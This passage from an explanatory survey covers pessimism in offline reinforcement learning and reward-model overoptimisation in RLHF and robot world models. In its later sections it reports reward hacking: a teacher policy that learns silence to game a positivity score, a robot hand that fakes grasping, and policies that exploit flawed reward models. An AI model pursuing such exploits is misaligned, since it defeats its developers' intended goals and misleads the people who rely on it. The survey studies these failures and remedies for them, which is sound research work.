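Large penalties clearly hurt performance. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because the researchers tuned the other settings for that version. Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On Hopper's medium dataset, which has narrow coverage, NEUBAY scored only 54.2, and a suitable penalty raised this to 105.8. But each dataset that benefited needed a different penalty, and finding the right one requires tests in the true environment.

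The last column suggests that adapting during deployment may not explain NEUBAY's advantage in every task. Removing the memory ruined performance in AntMaze but made little difference to the walking robots, and the average on NeoRL even rose slightly. Where removing it did little harm, the long simulated runs may have mattered more than adaptation. The slot machines remain the clearest demonstration that adaptation itself can help.

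### Less pessimism, but still some restraint

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also drops the penalty for uncertainty. Its method, PSPO, trains ten models and repeatedly changes how often it draws simulated steps from each, drawing more often from those whose predictions agree with the program's current value estimates.

PSPO averaged 91.2 across 18 D4RL datasets, and the next best method, the pessimistic PMDB, averaged 88.2. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.029 for this difference, which fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.06, so the evidence for PSPO's advantage is modest.

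Lin and colleagues call PSPO free of pessimism, and its models did predict higher returns than the true ones throughout training. But the method also penalises a policy for moving away from the one that produced the data. When they removed this penalty, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 5 to 79 per cent. A learner can therefore do without penalties based on model uncertainty, but these results don't show that it can safely ignore how far it has moved from its data.

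### When learning continues after deployment

A policy that keeps learning after deployment can correct some of its mistakes, which changes how much caution it should start with. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same data with different amounts of caution. The most optimistic policy maximised the predicted reward, and the most pessimistic one avoided uncertain predictions. The pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the optimistic policy did best when the researchers changed the physics and the rewards. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings. One likely reason is that the pessimistic policy stays where its model seems reliable, but its estimate of where that is comes from the old task.

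The paper's method, HiP3, postpones the choice. It trains a pool of policies offline, tries them briefly on the new task and keeps the most promising ones. At every step it then picks one of these based on the current state and updates only that one. After 100,000 steps of further learning, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. Keeping only one policy lowered the score in all 12 changed settings.

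MBPO, which learned from scratch with no offline data, averaged 71.9 on unchanged tasks and 59.4 on changed ones. The best of the three other pretrained methods in the main comparison averaged 65.7 and 44.9. Cautious pretraining can therefore lead to worse results than starting from scratch, although MBPO also had a learned model, which those three methods lacked.

HiP3's performance initially drops when it starts learning online, as with earlier methods. In a simulator, this wastes only computing time. In medicine or education, where Jiang and Xie warn against early mistakes, a better average after 100,000 steps may not justify the drop.

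### When the probabilities are wrong

An average-case planner needs probabilities that its dataset may not supply. No recorded trip entered the unsurveyed wing, so the posterior there is the same as the designers' prior. Suppose they put the chance of a staircase at 5 per cent. Trying the shortcut then averages 949 over 100 trips, even if a fall destroys the robot, so the planner tries it. If the staircase is there, the robot collects -20 instead of 600, and it can't learn from the fall because the fall destroys it.

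In practice, a small group of models approximates the posterior, and it may leave out a hazard. If 100 models were independent draws from a correct posterior, a hazard with a probability of 1 per cent would be missing from all of them 37 per cent of the time. With five models, it would be missing 95 per cent of the time. Real models share a design and a dataset, so if one omits the hazard, the others may too. The policy would then have had no training in recognising it.

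PSPO's weighting can narrow the range further. On three HalfCheetah datasets, its ten models had about as much variety as 1.3 to 2 equally weighted ones. PSPO also gives more weight to models that agree with the current value estimates, so a model whose errors support an overestimate may gain influence.

An opponent makes the difficulty worse. A posterior based on KataGo's practice games would have given little weight to the ring-shaped groups that later defeated it, so an average-case planner would have spent little effort on them. To defend against this, the planner needs a posterior that predicts what an opponent would choose after studying the policy, and it can't get that from past frequencies.

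Pessimistic planning asks for less. The staircase still has to be in the plausible set, but nobody needs to know how likely it is.

Designers can also use the rewards to get some of the caution that people want from pessimism. The threshold of 0.61 applies when the only loss from destroying the robot is its future deliveries. If the designers give its destruction a reward of -5,000, an average-case planner tries the shortcut only when $p$ is above 0.93. This helps with harms they have thought of, but not with a hazard that the posterior leaves out. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

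### Return or regret

In the example of the two buildings, minimising the largest possible loss led to a slightly different choice from maximising the lowest return. Theorists call this loss, measured against the best policy for each environment, *regret*. Over the robot's 100 trips, the two rules can disagree much more:

| Policy | Return if the wing is safe | Return if it has a staircase | Lowest return | Largest regret |
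|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the corridor | 600 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Try the shortcut once, when a fall spoils one trip | 1,000 | 574 | 574 | 26 |
| Try the shortcut once, when a fall destroys the robot | 1,000 | -20 | -20 | 620 |

If a fall spoils only one trip, the robot should take the corridor to maximise its lowest return, which is 600 there and 574 if it tries the shortcut. To minimise its largest regret, it should try the shortcut, because that regret is 26, compared with 400 for the corridor. If a fall destroys the robot, the corridor is the better choice under both rules. The regret rule counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so it takes repetition and irreversibility into account without an estimate of $p$.

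Minimax regret is as sensitive to imagined rewards as pessimism is to imagined disasters. Suppose the designers can't rule out that a shortcut pays 1,000 on a single trip. Staying in the corridor could then cause a regret of up to 994, while taking the shortcut could cause at most 26. The planner therefore takes the shortcut, however unlikely the 1,000 is. A bound on rewards limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

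### Is pessimism the best possible rule?

Theorists usually measure offline learners by regret, and by that measure pessimism is less special than the earlier guarantees may suggest. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a choice among $k$ actions, where action $i$ has $n_i$ records with an average reward of $\hat\mu_i$. They consider every rule that picks the action with the highest

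$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

The rule is pessimistic when $\alpha$ is negative, optimistic when it is positive, and equivalent to naive planning when it is zero. No rule can have worst-case regret below roughly $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the least-recorded action. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule come within a logarithmic factor of that limit, as long as $\alpha$ is not too far from zero.

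In the thousand-action example of Buckman and colleagues, naive planning almost always failed and pessimism succeeded, but a similar example gives the opposite result. Suppose the action with 10,000 trials succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and each of the other 999 has one trial and succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The pessimistic planner gives the first action a lower bound of about 0.07 and all the others a bound of 0. It therefore picks the first, whose success rate is 0.89 below that of the others. Naive planning picks an action whose only trial succeeded, and that action succeeds 99 per cent of the time. When some actions have only one trial, every rule does badly in its worst case.

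Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does nearly as well in every environment as the best rule for that environment, even when there are only two actions. A rule that favours the first action makes fewer mistakes where that action is better, and more where it is worse. A rule can't favour both actions, and the ratio of its regret to that of a rule that favours the better action can grow without limit as records accumulate. With many records, though, both regrets in the proof are tiny, so a large ratio may matter little in practice.

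Two of their results favour pessimism. Pessimism needs only one good action with many records, whereas optimism needs many records of every action that is worse than some good one. If the well-recorded actions are chosen at random, pessimism's condition is met far more often. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, the pessimistic rule has the better regret bound in at least 99.6 per cent of cases, though the figure is only 50 per cent with two actions. In simulations, the share of problems in which pessimism did best quickly approached 100 per cent as the number of actions grew.

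The actions in real records aren't chosen at random. Medical records mostly contain treatments that doctors expected to work, which favors pessimism further. Records of a poor policy may contain mainly bad actions, and then an optimistic planner does better. NEUBAY's good results on some low-quality datasets fit this pattern.

The other result uses a different measure of performance. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's regret by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the records. Under this measure pessimism is nearly optimal, while naive and optimistic planning can be arbitrarily worse. The measure penalizes a planner much less for missing a good action when the records contain little data about it. That is reasonable for an offline learner, but a designer who cares mainly about undiscovered opportunities would have no reason to adopt it.

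In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) take the result to suggest that pessimism may have no special role in offline learning, yet pessimism is useful in their own work. In each of $n$ rounds, an adversary sets the reward of every action. The learner chooses an action but sees only the reward of another action, chosen by a fixed behaviour policy. The adversary can put the best rewards on actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes, so no learner can guarantee that it will match the best action.

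Gabbianelli and colleagues promise instead to do nearly as well as any policy that the observations cover. A standard method divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it, which corrects for rare actions on average but makes their estimates very unstable. They add a small number to that probability, which lowers all the estimates, and lowers those for rare actions the most. For $K$ actions, the expected regret against a policy $\pi$ is then at most

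$$\sqrt{2\,C\,n\ln K},\qquad C=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_B(a)}$$

Here $\pi_B$ is the behaviour policy, and the learner's settings depend on $C$. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and ten actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Against an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time, the bound is about 300. If the rarest action appears once in 10,000 rounds, the usual bound without the pessimistic adjustment is of order 10,000, the maximum total reward.

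### Asking a mentor

A robot that is unsure about the shortcut could also ask someone who knows the building. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that does this. It learns as it acts, and at any step it may let a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust.

The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, such as 95 per cent. It then plans for the worst of these. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. It asks the mentor when this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case value is zero.

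The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among the candidates, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount. The candidates need not be simple, and the environment may depend on the whole history. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

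Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, the agent considers a possible world that matches the real one until the event occurs and gives zero reward afterwards. Until then, observations can't count against this world. If $\beta$ is high enough, the world stays in the set that the agent plans for, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. This works even if the designers can't describe the event, provided that checking for it is no harder than the computations the agent's models may use.

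If $w$ is the initial probability of the true environment, and $c$ is the initial probability of the matching world divided by $w$, then the chance that the protection fails is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

With $w=0.01$ and $c=0.1$, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires $\beta=0.99999$. Letting the mentor act alone at first can raise the probability assigned to the true environment and make this requirement easier to meet.

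The robot has never entered the unsurveyed wing, so if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably leave the first entry to its mentor. If the mentor takes the shortcut and it works, the robot can use it afterwards. Suppose the wing has a 20 per cent chance of being safe and a fall would destroy the robot. If the robot tried the shortcut without waiting for the mentor, its average return over 100 trips would be 416 lower. If the mentor can inspect the wing without risk, the inspection is worth up to 80.

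The protection applies to harmful and useful novelty alike, so the agent needs the mentor for its first trip by a better route as much as for its first trip down a staircase. It also fails if the mentor causes the disaster. Requests to the mentor eventually become rare, but the theorem sets no limit on how many the agent makes before then. Cohen and Hutter explain that general limits on regret are impossible when an environment may contain traps, because one wrong step can rule out recovery. Their agent also requires far too much computation to run, except with very simple sets of models.

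## Does the same failure occur in today's language models and robots?

Language models do fail in this way, and several research groups have measured it. The evidence for robots is thinner.

A company that trains a chatbot can't have a person grade every answer the program tries. Instead, it collects a limited number of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. It then fits a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score and learns to predict those choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

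$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

where $r$ is the score, so an answer that scores 1 point higher wins about 73 per cent of the time. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model answers many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Here the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the comparisons are the dataset. The dataset contains almost none of the answers a language model could write. If the longer answer in a comparison was usually the better one, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then makes the language model's answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the score keeps rising even though readers would now prefer shorter ones.

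### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to help explain a pattern they measured. Human labels were too expensive for precise measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against a small model and scored the results with the large one, treating its scores as the truth.

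One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the new policy $\pi$ had moved from the original $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big]$$

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the true score closely followed

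$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$.

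Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, because the optimiser's curse alone would not explain it. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would still rise, only more slowly than the predicted one.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in a simplified setting where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain is no larger than

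$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons include at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from about 7 to 13, so 500 times as much data justifies less than twice the divergence.

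The formula's shape still fitted well even though real reward models generalise from one answer to another. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true score, compared with 99.0 per cent for a curve based on $\ln M$ and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in $M$.

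The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains language models on medical questions, using a checklist of criteria as the reward. On a separate set of harder questions, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then declined, while the checklist score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar test on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

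A flawed reward model doesn't always make the answers worse, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every answer equally does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. To do harm, the errors have to favour the answers that optimisation finds.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Training then maximises

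$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect as stopping the training early. The policy moved less far, but its true score at any given distance was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

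In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the KL penalty grows too slowly. If a policy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original model does, the coverage ratio for that answer is 1,000, but the KL divergence includes only the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9. They add a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the average coverage ratio itself.

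Their example resembles the two buildings that could not be distinguished using the delivery robot's records. Half the time, the original model gives a safe answer worth 0.5. Otherwise it gives one of 1,000 rare answers, all equally likely. One of two particular rare answers is worth 1, and all the other rare answers are worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 per cent chance that neither of the two appears in the data, in which case the data can't show which of them is worth 1.

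Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the worthless answer a high score. With $\beta=0.05$, the policy trained with the KL penalty gives that answer about 96 per cent of the time, and its average reward is about 0.02. With the chi-squared penalty added at the same strength, the policy gives the worthless answer about 0.5 per cent of the time, and its average reward is nearly 0.5. A larger $\beta$ would also prevent the mistake here, but it would keep the policy closer to the original model's poor answers. Huang and colleagues construct a second example in which no value of $\beta$ makes the KL penalty work well.

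They then tested the idea on summaries of online posts, using a language model with a billion parameters. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model and has the KL penalty built in. Another language model judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Win rate with chi-squared penalty | Win rate with DPO |
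|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods are about equal in the first row, which is a standard setup. The stronger penalty mainly protects developers who train for too long or set $\beta$ too low. This protection is useful when they can't measure the true score, but the penalty does little for a well-tuned system.

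### When the original model is only an imitator

The original language model learned to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the KL penalty unreliable in novel situations. Suppose a careful person would never take a certain action. An imitator with no records of similar situations can't rule the action out and might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes the action would then have a KL divergence of only 6.9 from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

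Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the person will behave as before until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever maximises the reward. The records contain no case of the event, so they can't contradict this hypothesis. If its program is $k$ bits longer than that of the ordinary hypothesis, a policy that acts this way after the event has a divergence of at most about $k$ bits, or $0.7k$ in the units used above. This limit is the same however long the policy acts.

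More records tighten the limit only indirectly and extremely slowly, because as simpler events occur, the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. In Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, a similar hypothesis about unprecedented events made the agent cautious because it planned for the worst. An ordinary imitator averages over its hypotheses, which allows the bad action.

To see whether real systems behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's original model. Another network scored how positive the student's replies were, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher's total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens, or word fragments.

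The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the teacher's divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this less consistently. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who behaves this way. Another language model chose the original teacher over the one with a limit of 20 in 88.7 per cent of comparisons.

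The experiment shows that a policy can switch an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little penalty. The argument for catastrophic outcomes also assumes that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the experiment does not show. The proof concerns an imitator that nobody can build.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If one of those hypotheses is true, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the person being imitated. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, so the proposal remains untested.

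### Pessimistic reward models

Developers can also lower the reward model's score where it is uncertain. A common method trains several reward models and combines their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers the main ways of combining them:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the reward models. If there are two models and they score an answer 1 and 5, the result approaches the mean of 3 as $\beta$ grows and the minimum of 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero. At $\beta=1$ it is about 1.7.

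Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it, because all the members can make the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members had separate pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much independent information $J$ reward models contain when the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$:

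$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Ten reward models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so someone has to check answers by other means. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that, without such checks, the reward from an ensemble of evaluators kept rising late in training while the language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

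In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a different measure of uncertainty, which worked better. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so they use the size of its error as the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of samples and then when choosing from 512.

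| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline in every test. The small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two rows are a harder test. In those rows, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model did more harm than good. Some of the benefit may come from penalizing badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format.

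Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model against the policy, much as RAMBO trains its model of the environment. The reward model must fit the human comparisons while giving low scores to the answers that best-of-64 selection would pick. They measured how often a judge preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
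|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries, while the pessimistic one gave its best result. The pessimistic policy had a divergence of 114 from the original, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary policy with a penalty, so a large departure is not harmful in itself. But the pessimistic policy's 40.8 per cent was hardly better than the ordinary policy's 40.2, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it. The gain was larger in a task of writing positive film reviews, where the researchers could measure the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward model with a penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

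Xu and colleagues also re-ran the chi-squared method on the summaries. It scored 39.2 per cent and DPO scored 38.8, which again suggests little difference at ordinary settings. Like Huang and colleagues, they used language models with about a billion parameters, while Yu, Wu and Block used one with 3 billion. Companies deploy much larger models, in which the size of these effects may differ.

### Robots that train in a learned simulator

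Researchers now train some robots in a *video world model*, a network that predicts what a camera would see after each movement. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a robot policy this way and uses a second network to classify the predicted video as a success or a failure. Both networks can be wrong, and *WoVR* (2026) warns that a world model can produce a convincing video of something physically impossible, which then counts as a success.

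Part of the problem comes from the training data. *VLAW* (2026) describes world models as too optimistic because most of their data show successful demonstrations. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds them especially weak on near misses, where a small error in movement decides the outcome. In a real-world test in *WMPO* (2025), a robot had to fit a square piece onto a stick. In one trial, the predicted video was accurate until the final frame but did not show the piece getting stuck.

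Most remedies add data instead of pessimism. VLAW runs the policy on a real robot, records its successes and failures, and retrains the world model on them. World-VLA-Loop also alternates between improving the policy and improving the world model. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects failures from deliberately disturbed simulations and from half-trained policies, so that its model stops predicting success when the robot's actions would fail. Robot developers can collect failures because dropping a cup does little harm. WoVR instead restricts how training uses the world model, which is closer to pessimistic planning.

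WoVR reports higher success rates on real robots, but these do not show how much its policies still exploit errors in the world model. Measuring that would require comparing each policy's success rate in the world model with its rate on the real robot, repeatedly during training. Without such measurements, the case for pessimism in these systems rests mainly on their similarity to older tests with simulated robots.

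### When the reward was wrong from the start

Gao and colleagues distinguish reward models that predict human judgments badly from human judgments that don't reflect what people want. For the second problem, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model that gave this behavior a high score had predicted the human judgments correctly. Thousands of similar comparisons would only have reduced the model's uncertainty, and the models in an ensemble would have given similar scores, so a penalty for uncertainty would have been close to zero.

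The silent teacher is a similar case. Positive replies were a poor measure of good teaching, and more data on how positive replies sound would not have changed that. A limit on behaviour can still help because, unlike pessimism about the reward model's predictions, it keeps the policy close to what a trusted person would do even if the reward is wrong. The pessimistic imitator is meant to impose such a limit.

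In practice, the two problems can look the same. The medical checklist's score may have risen because the grader scored unfamiliar answers too highly, or because the checklist left out something important. Developers can check by showing the optimised answers to the people whose judgments the reward is supposed to predict. If those people reject the answers, the reward model has extrapolated badly, and pessimism or more comparisons should help. If they approve of answers that still serve users badly, the developers need a different reward.
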